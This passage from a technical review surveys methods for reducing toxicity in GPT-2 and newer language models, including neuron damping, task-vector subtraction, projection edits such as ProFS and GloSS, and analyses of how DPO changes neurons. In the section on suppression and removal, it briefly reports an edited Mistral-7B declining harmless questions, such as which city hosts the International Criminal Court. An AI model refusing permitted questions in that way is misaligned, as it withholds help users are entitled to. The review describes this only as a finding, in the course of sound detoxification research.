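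There is still good reason to expect neurons that detect toxic text to affect what the model generates. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff point out that a model which generates text word by word continues the topic of its input, so text about football makes football words more probable. Insults probably make further insults more probable in the same way, so a neuron that detects them would help the model predict the next word.

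They also had evidence from GPT-2, where activating the 30 best detectors of the concept "man" made "he" more probable after "The nurse said that" than activating 10 random sets of 30 neurons did. But the effect did not decline steadily with rank, as neurons ranked 121 to 150 had a larger effect than some higher-ranked groups. The experiment also shows only that activating detectors can add a concept. Removing a concept is harder if other neurons can produce it too.

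Turning down the detectors helped less after toxic prompts than after non-toxic ones. If detectors sustain toxicity as described above, it should have helped more after toxic prompts, where they are most active. One possible reason for the smaller effect is that attention heads, which AurA doesn't change, can still carry information about the insults in the prompt to later tokens.

The random-neuron control on MPT-7B is the most direct test of whether it matters which neurons are chosen. Suau and colleagues halved the responses of randomly chosen neurons in five runs and compared this with halving the responses of the top detectors. Halving random neurons raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so a comparable disturbance does not by itself make the text less toxic.

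The control shows that the selected neurons have an effect as a group, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that they generate toxicity. A few hundred of them could produce the whole effect, while others do nothing or even counteract it. The control also doesn't show that the group is specific to toxicity, since turning down neurons that respond to anger or informal language might lower the score as well. A stricter comparison would turn down equally good detectors of an unrelated concept, such as sport. The published control covers neither GPT-2 nor AurA's graded factors.

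Research on other models supports a cautious reading. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked neurons in a multilingual version of BERT by how much information they carried about grammatical properties such as number and gender, then changed the top neurons to see whether the model's predictions changed accordingly. The neurons that encoded a property partly overlapped with those the model used for it. A simple ranking by differences in average activity found more of the neurons in use than two rankings based on trained classifiers. This is mildly encouraging for AurA, which also scores each neuron without training a classifier.

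*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) helps to reconcile conflicting results in image recognition. The study found that a neuron that responded to one class of image was often unimportant for overall accuracy, but its selectivity predicted reasonably well how much it mattered for that class. AurA's results in GPT-2 XL fit this pattern, since it had a clear effect on toxic comments and hardly any on Wikipedia.

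Later methods try to select components by their effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes SAE features that mainly analyse the input from those that mainly affect the output. Wang and colleagues score attention heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that the output is toxic with a head's signal present and not toxic without it. They can't observe both outcomes for the same text, so they estimate a lower bound from ordinary examples. They don't claim to have fully identified causes, so even this causal score needs to be checked with an intervention.

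### Changes to the method since 2024

AurA moves every response towards zero, which may not be a normal value for the neuron. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on harmless text and 6 on toxic text. Multiplying its responses by 0.5 would reduce these averages to 2 and 3, both below the usual level for harmless text. Subtracting 2 from every response would bring the toxic average down to that level, but would also lower the harmless average to 2.

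Rodríguez and colleagues compared a shift of this kind, which they call Mean-AcT, with AurA. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, AurA lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 2.1%, and the shift lowered it to 0.5%. Both raised perplexity on Wikipedia by about 0.2. However, the shift lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 1.5 points, compared with 0.1 for AurA. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the toxicity rates were much closer, at 1.9% with AurA and 1.4% with the shift.

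Another problem is that damping a neuron involved in several concepts affects all of them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes changing a neuron only when its activity falls in the range typical of the unwanted concept. Across 14 classes, halving activity only within that range reduced accuracy on other concepts much less than halving it everywhere. However, the edit can no longer be folded into the weights as a fixed factor, because the software has to check each neuron's activity as the model runs.

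## Editing the weights directly

Editing the stored weights produces a new model that generates text without extra steps such as subtracting or cutting anything. AurA shares this advantage because its factors can be folded into the weights. Task arithmetic finds its edit by fine-tuning a copy of the model on toxic text, whereas ProFS (projection filter for subspaces) calculates one from the model's internal activity on pairs of toxic and non-toxic passages.

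### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

τ = θ_toxic − θ

Here θ lists all the original weights (774 million numbers in GPT-2 Large), and θ_toxic lists the same weights after fine-tuning on toxic text. The edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ − λτ

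where λ sets the strength. If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, its entry in τ is 0.04, and subtracting half of τ sets that weight to 0.48. Fine-tuning makes toxic text more probable, so a small move in the opposite direction should make it less probable. Nothing guarantees that a larger move will do the same, or that it will spare ordinary text.

This method therefore uses fine-tuning only to find the edit. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on online comments from the Civil Comments dataset that had toxicity scores above 0.8. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and kept the largest that raised perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by no more than 0.5 points. Then they generated 1,000 texts from the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with Detoxify.

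They compared the edit with three alternatives: gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments badly, a random vector as long as the task vector in every layer, and fine-tuning on comments with toxicity scores below 0.2. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
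| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | Over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

Subtracting the task vector removed five-sixths of the toxic texts and added only 0.03 nats of loss. It did better on both measures than fine-tuning on non-toxic comments.

The random vector shows that the size of the change doesn't explain the result, but it is a weak control. In 774 million dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any direction that matters, and this one didn't change perplexity either. Subtracting a task vector learned from non-toxic comments would be a stronger test, because it would show how much of the effect comes from moving away from online comments in general.

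Gradient ascent destroyed the model. A very small step of gradient ascent changes the weights in much the same way as a very small subtraction of a task vector. But the training that produces the task vector slows as the model gets better at predicting toxic text, whereas gradient ascent can continue without limit because the loss has no maximum. Less gradient ascent might have worked. In image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that blending the original weights with those from gradient ascent gave a better trade-off than subtracting a task vector.

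### Smaller models and unwanted contents

Task arithmetic worked less well in the smaller versions of GPT-2. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in Small, where the random vector gave 3.2%. With 1,000 texts per model, the drop in Small is from 37 toxic texts to 25, which chance could easily produce. The limit of 0.5 perplexity points was also stricter for Small, since it allows about 0.02 nats of damage there and 0.03 in Large. Li and colleagues used task arithmetic as a baseline on GPT-2 Small and saw a moderate drop in toxicity, but they allowed much more damage.

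Ilharco and colleagues used a fairly mild opening. They also tested GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, where larger values of λ lowered its expected maximum toxicity with little change in perplexity, but they acknowledge that a lot of toxicity remained on the challenge subset.

A task vector contains everything fine-tuning changed, probably including the style and subjects of online comments as well as their insults. Subtracting it could make GPT-2 worse at writing harmless comments, and perplexity on Wikipedia would hardly measure this. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports a similar problem in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where an ordinary task vector could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming other tasks. The paper proposes removing whatever the toxic vector shares with the task vectors of seven unrelated models, including one trained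 on physics books. Subtracting the remaining vector reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

The method also needs a behaviour that fine-tuning can strengthen. In their image experiments, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction worked best for tasks on which fine-tuning had helped most. If a model already shows a behaviour strongly, fine-tuning adds little and the task vector captures the behaviour only roughly. Fine-tuning had a large effect on GPT-2 Large, raising its share of toxic texts from 4.8% to 57%. Each new model also needs its own toxic copy and its own λ. In *UniDetox*, task arithmetic kept GPT-2 XL's text diverse but removed less toxicity than fine-tuning on text designed to detoxify a model.

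### From paired passages to a toxic subspace

ProFS needs no fine-tuning. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of passages that Lee and colleagues had created for DPO. Each pair has a non-toxic passage based on Wikipedia text and a toxic variant that PPLM generated. In one pair, NY 92 "begins as a short film" in the non-toxic passage and "begins as a dumpster fire" in the toxic one.

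For each layer they want to edit, Uppaal and colleagues then do the following:

1. Run both passages through the model, record one vector of internal activity for each, and subtract the non-toxic vector from the toxic one. This gives a difference dᵢ for each pair.
2. Average the vectors of the non-toxic passages to get μ, and remove from every dᵢ the part that points along μ.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to the differences and keep the top k directions, u₁ to u_k. In GPT-2 Medium, k is 2.
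4. Remove these directions from the matrix W that holds the layer's value vectors, replacing W with (I − P)W, where P = Σ uⱼuⱼᵀ.

The reasoning comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains data as sums of a few hidden components. Uppaal and colleagues assume that a passage's vector is the sum of parts for very common words, the subject, noise and, in toxic passages, toxicity. Subtracting one vector in a pair from the other cancels the subject part to the extent that the two passages share a subject. The cancellation is incomplete because many pairs diverge after the opening words.

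The directions in layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium fit this account. The first matches profanities and the second matches "damn", "stupid" and "kinda". The third and fourth match topic words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", so the edit removes only the first two. In layer 16, though, the third direction matches sexual and criminal terms, and the edit leaves it in place. Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice of directions can badly damage the model.

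### A numerical example of projection

Suppose that the residual stream had only two dimensions and that the toxic direction was u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The value vector (2, 1) matches it by

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

Subtracting 2u, or (1.2, 1.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The neuron can no longer move the stream along u, however active it becomes.

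A neuron with the value vector (1, −2) pushes the stream away from toxic words. The vector's dot product with u is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so projection adds u and gives (1.6, −1.2), which no longer has this effect. Projection removes every contribution along u, including the helpful ones.

In GPT-2 Medium, the edit removes 2 of 1,024 dimensions in each edited layer, a much smaller share than in a two-dimensional example, where removing one direction leaves only a line. Steering shifts the residual stream by a fixed amount at every token, whereas the edit only stops the edited MLPs from writing along the toxic directions. Attention heads and unedited layers can still write along those directions.

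### The mean and the choice of layers

The average vector μ matches commas and words such as "and", "the" and "in". Their counts differ between the two passages, so subtraction doesn't cancel them. Without step 2, they would dominate the differences. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped that step, toxicity fell to 0.099, but perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

Centring the data would usually mean subtracting the average difference from every difference, but Step 2 does not do this. Subtracting the average would discard whatever the toxic passages have in common, presumably most of what the edit has to find.

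The choice of layers matters just as much. The table shows results for GPT-2 Medium, using 500 pairs. Toxicity is the average Detoxify score on the challenge subset, and perplexity is measured on WikiText-2.

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 29.70 | – |
| 1–10 | 0.746 | 38.41 | 0.26 |
| 5–15 | 0.448 | 30.06 | 0.01 |
| 10–20 | 0.320 | 30.37 | 0.02 |
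| 15–24 | 0.268 | 32.50 | 0.09 |
| All 24 | 0.498 | 46.25 | 0.44 |

Editing the early layers made the text much more toxic. The main text says that the edit starts at layer 11, but an appendix gives layers 15 to 24, and the headline results match the appendix's row for those layers.

Uppaal and colleagues conclude that editing higher layers best preserves the model's abilities. In their results, however, editing layers 10 to 20 achieved three-quarters of the reduction in toxicity with about a quarter of the added loss, which suggests a slightly different choice of layers.

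### ProFS and DPO with few examples

ProFS needed far fewer pairs than DPO. The figures below are averages over three random samples of pairs.

| Pairs | DPO: toxicity | DPO: perplexity | ProFS: toxicity | ProFS: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.479 | 29.71 | 0.407 | 31.19 |
| 50 | 0.474 | 29.75 | 0.306 | 31.37 |
| 500 | 0.376 | 29.78 | 0.268 | 32.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.376 | 29.78 | 0.266 | 32.26 |

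With 50 pairs, ProFS reduced toxicity by 36%, while DPO had almost no effect. The ProFS result varied somewhat with the choice of pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.035 between samples. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds on one graphics processor and DPO took 187 seconds.

A bound on the error in the toxic direction helps to explain why so few pairs are enough. For a single toxic direction and random noise, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to

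1/√N + 1/√D

where N is the number of pairs and D is the width of the stream. With D at 1,024, the sum is 0.17 for 50 pairs, 0.08 for 500 and 0.06 for 1,000. The second term doesn't depend on N, so the benefit of more pairs levels off, as it does in the table.

The comparison with DPO is less one-sided than the toxicity scores suggest. With 500 pairs, ProFS added 0.09 nats of loss and DPO added 0.003, so the two methods weren't matched on side effects. DPO also improves with more data. Lee and colleagues' full collection has 24,576 pairs, and their DPO model cut toxicity by 54%, compared with 44% for ProFS, and added about 0.07 nats of loss. They used a different classifier, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the advantage of ProFS is that it needs less data and time.

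### Flipped labels

Uppaal and colleagues also swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in some of the 500 pairs.

| Pairs swapped | DPO: toxicity | ProFS: toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.376 | 0.268 |
| 20% | 0.446 | 0.267 |
| 40% | 0.480 | 0.273 |
| 50% | 0.514 | 0.282 |

DPO lost its whole effect when 40% of the labels were wrong, while ProFS hardly changed. ProFS finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which ranks a direction u by the sum of (dᵢ · u)² over the differences dᵢ. Swapping the labels of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, which doesn't change the square. For example, the difference (3, 4) has a dot product of 5 with the direction (0.6, 0.8), and its reverse has a dot product of −5, so both add 25 to the sum.

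This argument treats μ as fixed. Swaps change it slightly, because some toxic passages enter the average, but Uppaal and colleagues found that the averages of toxic and non-toxic passages point in almost the same direction.

ProFS is robust to mislabeled pairs because it ignores which passage is labeled toxic. It finds the directions along which the passages in a pair differ most and removes them. Swapping the labels in every pair, in an attempt to make the model more toxic, would produce almost the same edit. ProFS is still vulnerable to badly chosen pairs, because its information about toxicity comes from the choice of pairs.

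Bias against identity terms in toxicity labels could produce mislabelled pairs. If a dataset pairs a harmless sentence about gay people, wrongly marked as toxic, with a harmless sentence about something else, the difference between them points towards words for a minority. With enough of these pairs, ProFS may remove that direction from the model.

The edit may also suppress some informal language, because the toxic passages are more informal than the Wikipedia-based ones. The second direction in layer 14 matches "really" and "kinda" as well as insults.

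Uppaal and colleagues report that ProFS also withstands label noise better than DExperts, whose toxicity score rose to 0.88. But the comparison isn't fair, because they completely swapped DExperts' toxic and non-toxic helper models, while for ProFS they swapped only half of the pairs.

### The argued link to DPO

According to Uppaal and colleagues, ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed. They use a simplified model with one weight matrix W, in which a token with output vector t gets the score t · Wx. The first step of DPO then changes W in proportion to the average, over all pairs, of

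t⁻(x⁻)ᵀ − t⁺(x⁺)ᵀ

The plus signs mark the toxic passage and the minus signs mark the non-toxic one. The vectors x contain the toxic part, the parts for common words, and noise. DPO needs many pairs to average out the last two, while ProFS extracts the toxic part directly.

The algebra matches ProFS only loosely, because the toxic part of x acts on the input side of W in this formula, whereas ProFS filters the output side. A measurement on GPT-2 Medium is better evidence. Uppaal and colleagues calculated DPO's first step for the MLP matrices and measured how much of it lay in the directions that ProFS removes. The share was well above the roughly 4% expected for a random matrix with two of 1,024 directions, or √(2/1,024). It was larger in later layers and when they used more pairs.

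The resemblance between ProFS and DPO is limited. If every training pair were swapped, DPO would learn to prefer toxic text, while ProFS would still remove the same directions. DPO's first step also gives little information about where hundreds of further steps would take the weights.

### Later weight edits

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) uses ProFS as its representative example of editing weights. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the strongest result for a more recent edit of GPT-2. It found that searching each layer separately often misses the toxic direction. In GPT-2 Medium, the top direction in the first two layers matched words such as "Painter" and "proper", and in the last layer it matched single letters and punctuation. ProFS doesn't edit the first two layers, so the problem in the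 last layer is the main one affecting its published results.

GloSS (global toxic subspace suppression) collects candidate directions from all layers. It scores each one by how many of its top tokens appear on a list of offensive words, keeps those with unusually high scores, and condenses them into a small set, which has four directions in GPT-2 Medium. It then projects this same set out of the MLP weights in every layer it edits. The table compares methods on the challenge subset, with 500 pairs for ProFS and GloSS and 2,000 for DPO.

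| Method | GPT-2 Medium: toxicity | GPT-2 Medium: perplexity | Mistral-7B: toxicity | Mistral-7B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 29.70 | 0.425 | 7.49 |
| DPO | 0.363 | 29.86 | 0.364 | 7.52 |
| ProFS | 0.268 | 32.50 | 0.304 | 7.99 |
| GloSS | 0.208 | 32.31 | 0.271 | 7.95 |

GloSS cut GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score by 57%, with slightly less damage than ProFS. Removing the same number of random directions barely changed toxicity and sometimes raised it. It remains unclear why GloSS beats ProFS. GloSS removes four directions from each edited layer, compared with two for ProFS, so the gain may not come from combining layers. Choosing directions with a list of offensive words also targets open profanity more than politely worded hostility.

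Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, compared GloSS in newer models with a simpler method, "self-examination", in which a model checks its own output for harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, GloSS lowered the toxicity score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.452 to 0.253 and raised its perplexity by 7%. Self-examination lowered the score to 0.243 and left perplexity almost unchanged. GloSS achieved lower scores than self-examination in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and in Gemma 2. GPT-2 is probably too weak to judge its own text this way, so there are fewer alternatives to a weight edit in that model.

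Projection affects an MLP's output on every text, but the effect of a weight edit can depend on the input. Beniwal and Singh's edit, tested on newer models but not on GPT-2, adds a multiple of δkᵀ/‖k‖² to a weight matrix. For an input x, the output changes by the same multiple of δ(k · x)/‖k‖². This change is large when x resembles the pattern k and zero when x is at right angles to it. Beniwal and Singh also limit the size of the change in the matrix to 10% of the original matrix's size.

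## Whether toxicity sits in a few neurons

How narrow a useful edit can be depends partly on where GPT-2's toxic output comes from. If a few dozen neurons produced most of it, an experimenter could silence them and leave the rest of the network alone. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Changing a few parts is enough to lower toxicity.
- A few parts account for most of the toxicity, or for most of the effect of a method such as DPO.
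- After an intervention, the model can no longer produce toxic text.

The results for 12 connections, 10 value vectors and a single subtracted direction show that small changes can lower toxicity, but they don't establish either of the other claims.

### What DPO changes in GPT-2 Medium

Lee and colleagues used DPO to lower GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the value vectors that promote swear words and insults remained. But when the model continued the challenge prompts, the toxic neurons were less active on average than before.

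To find out why, Lee and colleagues compared the residual stream before and after DPO. At layer 19, DPO had shifted the stream in much the same direction across prompts, and neuron 770, the closest match to their toxicity probe, activated less often.

This shift came from value vectors in the layers just before, most of which had changed slightly in the opposite direction. They had this effect because GeLU gives an idle neuron a small negative activity instead of exactly zero, and multiplying a vector by a negative number reverses it. To use invented numbers, if a neuron's activity is −0.1 and training moves its value vector by −0.002 along the direction of the shift, the neuron adds 0.0002 in that direction, and 50,000 such neurons add 10. Tiny changes to many idle neurons can therefore move the stream noticeably while every weight stays almost the same.

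Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses GPT-2's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. They supported this conclusion by restoring the toxic behaviour in the DPO model.

How the shift reduces toxicity is less clear. It could work through the toxic neurons, which add less to the residual stream when they are less active. It could also lower the scores of toxic words directly, as subtracting a toxic direction does, regardless of how active those neurons are. The drop in their activity is consistent with both explanations.

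### Patching the toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces activations in one model with values recorded from another, to test how much the toxic neurons matter. They recorded each neuron's average activation in the DPO model over 20 generated tokens for each challenge prompt. Then they set only the toxic neurons in the original model to those averages and had it continue the prompts. If DPO works by reducing these neurons' activity, the patched model should score about as low on toxicity as the DPO model.

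They chose the toxic neurons in two ways. One set contained the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe. The other was smaller and contained neurons with at least one toxic word among the ten tokens they promote most, as judged by GPT-4o. In GPT-2 Medium, this smaller set had 59 neurons. Patching them lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.479, while DPO lowered it to 0.210, so their share of DPO's effect was

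(0.545 − 0.479) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.066 / 0.335 = 19.7%

The shares were mostly much lower in newer models:

| Model | Neurons with toxic words | Their share of DPO's effect | Share for the top 256 | Top 256 as a share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% | 0.26% |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 1.96% | 3.14% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 2 | 3 | 0.41% | 2.47% | 0.11% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.63% | 16.5% | 0.06% |

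The smallest figures are very rough. Gemma 2's 0.41%, for example, comes from a change of 0.001 in the average toxicity score.

Toxic neurons therefore explain only a minority of DPO's effect, even in GPT-2 Medium. But these 256 neurons are only about one in 400 of the model's neurons, so they account for roughly 90 times as much of the effect as they would if it were spread evenly across the network. Patching may overstate their role, because holding a neuron at its average stops it from becoming very active on a particular text, and DPO doesn't prevent that.

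The two studies disagree less than this result might suggest, because Lee and colleagues had already described a shift that comes from many neurons. Yang and colleagues' result implies that most of the reduction in toxicity doesn't depend on suppressing the toxic neurons.

### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how far each neuron moves the stream along the probe vector W:

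mᵢ(vᵢ · W) / ‖W‖

DPO lowered this quantity for 58% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium and raised it for the other 42%. Yang and colleagues sorted the 58% into four groups by whether the neuron's value vector points towards the probe ("toxic") or away from it ("anti-toxic"), and whether its average activity was positive or negative before DPO.

| Value vector | Original activity | Change that lowers toxicity | Share of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium |
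|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Activity falls | 6.9% |
| Toxic | Negative | Activity falls further below zero | 39.1% |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Activity rises | 3.2% |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Activity rises towards zero | 50.9% |

The largest group is the least intuitive. A neuron in this group might have a value vector whose match with the probe direction is −2, and an activity of −0.10. Their product is +0.20, so this anti-toxic neuron pushes the stream slightly towards toxicity. If its activity rises to −0.08, the push shrinks to +0.16.

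Neurons with negative activity dominate the groups because 87% of all neurons in GPT-2 Medium have negative average activity. In the three newer models, only about half do. Their MLPs multiply the activation function's output by a second signal that can be positive or negative, which probably explains the even split. An account of DPO that relies on idle neurons may therefore fit GPT-2 better than newer models.

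Yang and colleagues then patched the groups into the original GPT-2 Medium one after another. The neuron counts below are calculated from the percentages above.

| Neurons patched | Number | Toxicity | Share of DPO's effect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.545 | – | 0.193 |
| Toxic, positive | About 4,000 | 0.407 | 41% | 0.191 |
| Plus anti-toxic, negative | About 33,000 | 0.216 | 98% | 0.183 |
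| Plus toxic, negative | About 56,000 | 0.194 | 105% | 0.170 |
| All four groups | 57,501 | 0.139 | 121% | 0.170 |

The shares can exceed 100% because patching leaves out the neurons that DPO changed in a way that increases toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, toxicity rose to 0.853.

Adding the last group, which has fewer than 2,000 neurons, lowered toxicity by 0.055, while adding the roughly 22,000 toxic neurons with negative activity lowered it by only 0.022. This suggests that a few thousand active neurons have a disproportionately large effect, although the order of patching could affect the comparison.

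The four groups are weaker evidence about DPO than they appear. DPO barely changes the value vectors, so a toxic neuron can join a group only if its activity fell, and an anti-toxic one only if its activity rose. Each group therefore moves in the helpful direction by construction. Across all the neurons in GPT-2 Medium, the correlation between the change in activity and the match with the probe was 0.004, and Yang and colleagues call the changes largely random. Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject would also move many neurons in a helpful direction by chance, and patching only those might lower toxicity too. That experiment would show how much of the result is specific to DPO.

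Patching all four groups also lowered the overlap with real Wikipedia text (F1) to 0.170, while DPO left it at 0.195. The patched model's loss stayed at 3.08 nats, which is surprising if the procedure really held more than half of the neurons at fixed values.

### Changing half of the neurons by 1%

Patching requires a DPO model to copy from. Yang and colleagues also designed an edit that needs only a probe. It changes a chosen fraction of the neurons by 1% of their activity, always in the direction that reduces their push towards toxicity:

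- Toxic neurons: multiply positive activity by 0.99 and negative activity by 1.01.
- Anti-toxic neurons: multiply positive activity by 1.01 and negative activity by 0.99.

Editing 55% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced toxicity to 0.203, slightly below DPO's 0.210. Perplexity did not change, but F1 fell from 0.193 to 0.183, close to the 0.180 that resulted from the stronger probe subtraction, which clearly damaged the model. The edit may therefore change the model's writing in ways that perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't capture. F1 also fell in the newer models. In Llama 3.1, for example, it fell from 0.225 to 0.196 with the edit, but only to 0.221 with DPO.

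A version without a probe worked almost as well. Yang and colleagues averaged the vocabulary vectors of five swear words, subtracted the average vector for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the result as the toxic direction. Toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell to 0.282 with 55% of the neurons and to 0.238 with 60%.

Results from some of the other settings are hard to reconcile with the explanation. According to the formula, changing activity by 5% should shift the stream about five times as far as changing it by 1%. Yet a 5% change to half of the neurons gave a toxicity score of 0.211, almost the same as a 1% change to 55% of them. Choosing the neurons with the weakest activity, where 1% is tiny, lowered toxicity further, to 0.111. The edit evidently reduces toxicity, but the reason is unclear from these figures.

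Subtracting one vector or removing a few directions from the weights also lowers toxicity, so even a perfect match with DPO's score wouldn't show that DPO works in the same way. Duan and colleagues describe toxicity as a small set of directions that many layers share. This is compatible with the patching results, because tens of thousands of neurons can each add a little along the same few directions. Removing only those directions can therefore still affect nearly every neuron.

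### Searching for toxic layers in newer models

In May 2026, Beniwal and Singh looked for toxicity in whole layers instead of single neurons, using five newer models. Their prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts and ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with neutral paraphrases. For each layer, they added up the absolute differences between its average activity on toxic and neutral prompts, then scaled down the outputs of the highest-scoring layers. They tested three ways of scaling on attention, MLPs or both, for a total of 90 configurations across the models and datasets.

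They also located layers by a second method, which compares how strongly the model's certainty about the next token depends on each layer for toxic and neutral text. This method guided their weight edits. The location varied:

| Model | Method | Where toxicity appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Activity | MLPs in layers 1–5 |
| Phi-2 | Activity | Attention and MLPs in early layers, MLPs in late ones |
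| Gemma 2 | Activity | Attention and MLPs in early layers, attention in late ones |
| TinyLlama | Gradients | Attention and MLPs in early layers |
| Llama 3.2 | Gradients | Attention and MLPs in layers 19–23 |

Some of this variation may come from the methods and prompts, because the Qwen2.5 result uses ParaDetox while the Phi-2 and Gemma 2 results use RealToxicityPrompts. The activity score also isn't adjusted for a layer's usual activity, so a layer with large outputs can score highly even if toxicity changes those outputs only slightly. Like AurA's detector scores, it shows which layers respond to toxic text, not which ones produce it.

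Beniwal and Singh describe toxicity as dispersed across components in their findings, but in their conclusion they suggest that it is "localized rather than distributed" because changing the top five layers or components was enough to reduce it. These statements are compatible if the first is about where toxicity comes from and the second is about what reduces it. However, their largest useful reduction came from editing the MLPs in nearly half of TinyLlama's layers (10 of 22), which lowered the share of unsafe responses from 44.6% to 29.8% and increased the loss by 0.10 nats.

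Those shares come from PolyGuard, one of the study's two safety classifiers. The other, Llama Guard, flagged only 4.4% of the responses before the edit and 3.0% after it. The classifiers' baselines differed by 25 to 40 percentage points overall, and they sometimes disagreed on whether an edit had helped. Beniwal and Singh think PolyGuard also penalises refusals, but they had no human ratings to settle the matter. Both classifiers gave a perfect score to a version of Llama 3.2 whose perplexity had risen from 22 to over 9,000.

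Comparing edits to a selected layer with edits to a random one is a better test of whether location matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, using a method called DINM. It finds the layer where the stream differs most between a safe and an unsafe response, then trains only that layer's value vectors on a single example. They also added a short instruction to every request. In Mistral-7B, an average of 97% of responses to harmful requests were safe after editing the selected layer, compared with 68% after editing a random one and 72% with the instruction alone. Editing one well-chosen layer was therefore enough to change the behaviour, although this doesn't show that the behaviour originated there.

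### Suppression and removal

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their edit, DINM, removed toxicity from the layer it changed. In Mistral-7B, they used a probe to measure how toxic that layer's value vectors were after DINM, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning. DPO and fine-tuning left the measured toxicity almost unchanged but shifted the activity flowing into the vectors, much as Lee and colleagues had found in GPT-2. DINM lowered the measured toxicity by 2.72% and left the incoming activity unchanged.

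This is weak evidence that DINM removes toxicity. DINM changes only the value vectors in one layer, which can't alter the activity reaching them for a given text, so that activity was bound to stay the same. Measured toxicity also fell by only 2.72%. Some of the safer behaviour may be indiscriminate refusal, since the edited Mistral-7B sometimes declined harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court. Wang and colleagues call their account of the mechanism hypothetical.

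Another approach is to train a new probe on the edited model and check whether it can still recognise toxic text. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained a model by DPO, using either one probe or ten to judge its outputs. The share of toxic outputs fell from 23% to about 14% or 15%. New probes trained afterwards still separated toxic from non-toxic text, with an AUROC of 0.926 in the one-probe version and 0.992 in the ten-probe version, so the model still represented toxicity clearly.

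A surviving representation of toxicity doesn't prove that the model can still write toxic text, though. A model may need to recognise an insult to continue a conversation politely, and a probe can't show whether the representation is used for that or for producing more insults.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the model's representation of toxicity. Their method, REPO, trains a small network to distinguish toxic and non-toxic continuations using the residual stream at each token. At the same time, it trains the language model to prevent the small network from distinguishing them, while keeping the language model's predictions on non-toxic text close to the original's. In GPT-2 Small, the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.512 to 0.191, and perplexity rose from 28.0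 to 28.2.

REPO's changes to the model were more concentrated than DPO's. In an example from GPT-2 Small, DPO altered the residual stream slightly across many tokens and layers, whereas REPO altered it strongly in the later layers and almost only at the toxic words. When Sepahvand and colleagues gave REPO's small network averages over several tokens instead of individual tokens, the changes spread out and the results got worse.

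With both methods, the neurons that changed most were those whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards or away from the toxic direction. Sepahvand and colleagues measured only the size of each change, while the near-zero correlation that Yang and colleagues found for DPO was based on its direction. Both results can hold if DPO changes the neurons most relevant to toxicity more than others, but moves them the wrong way almost as often as the right way.

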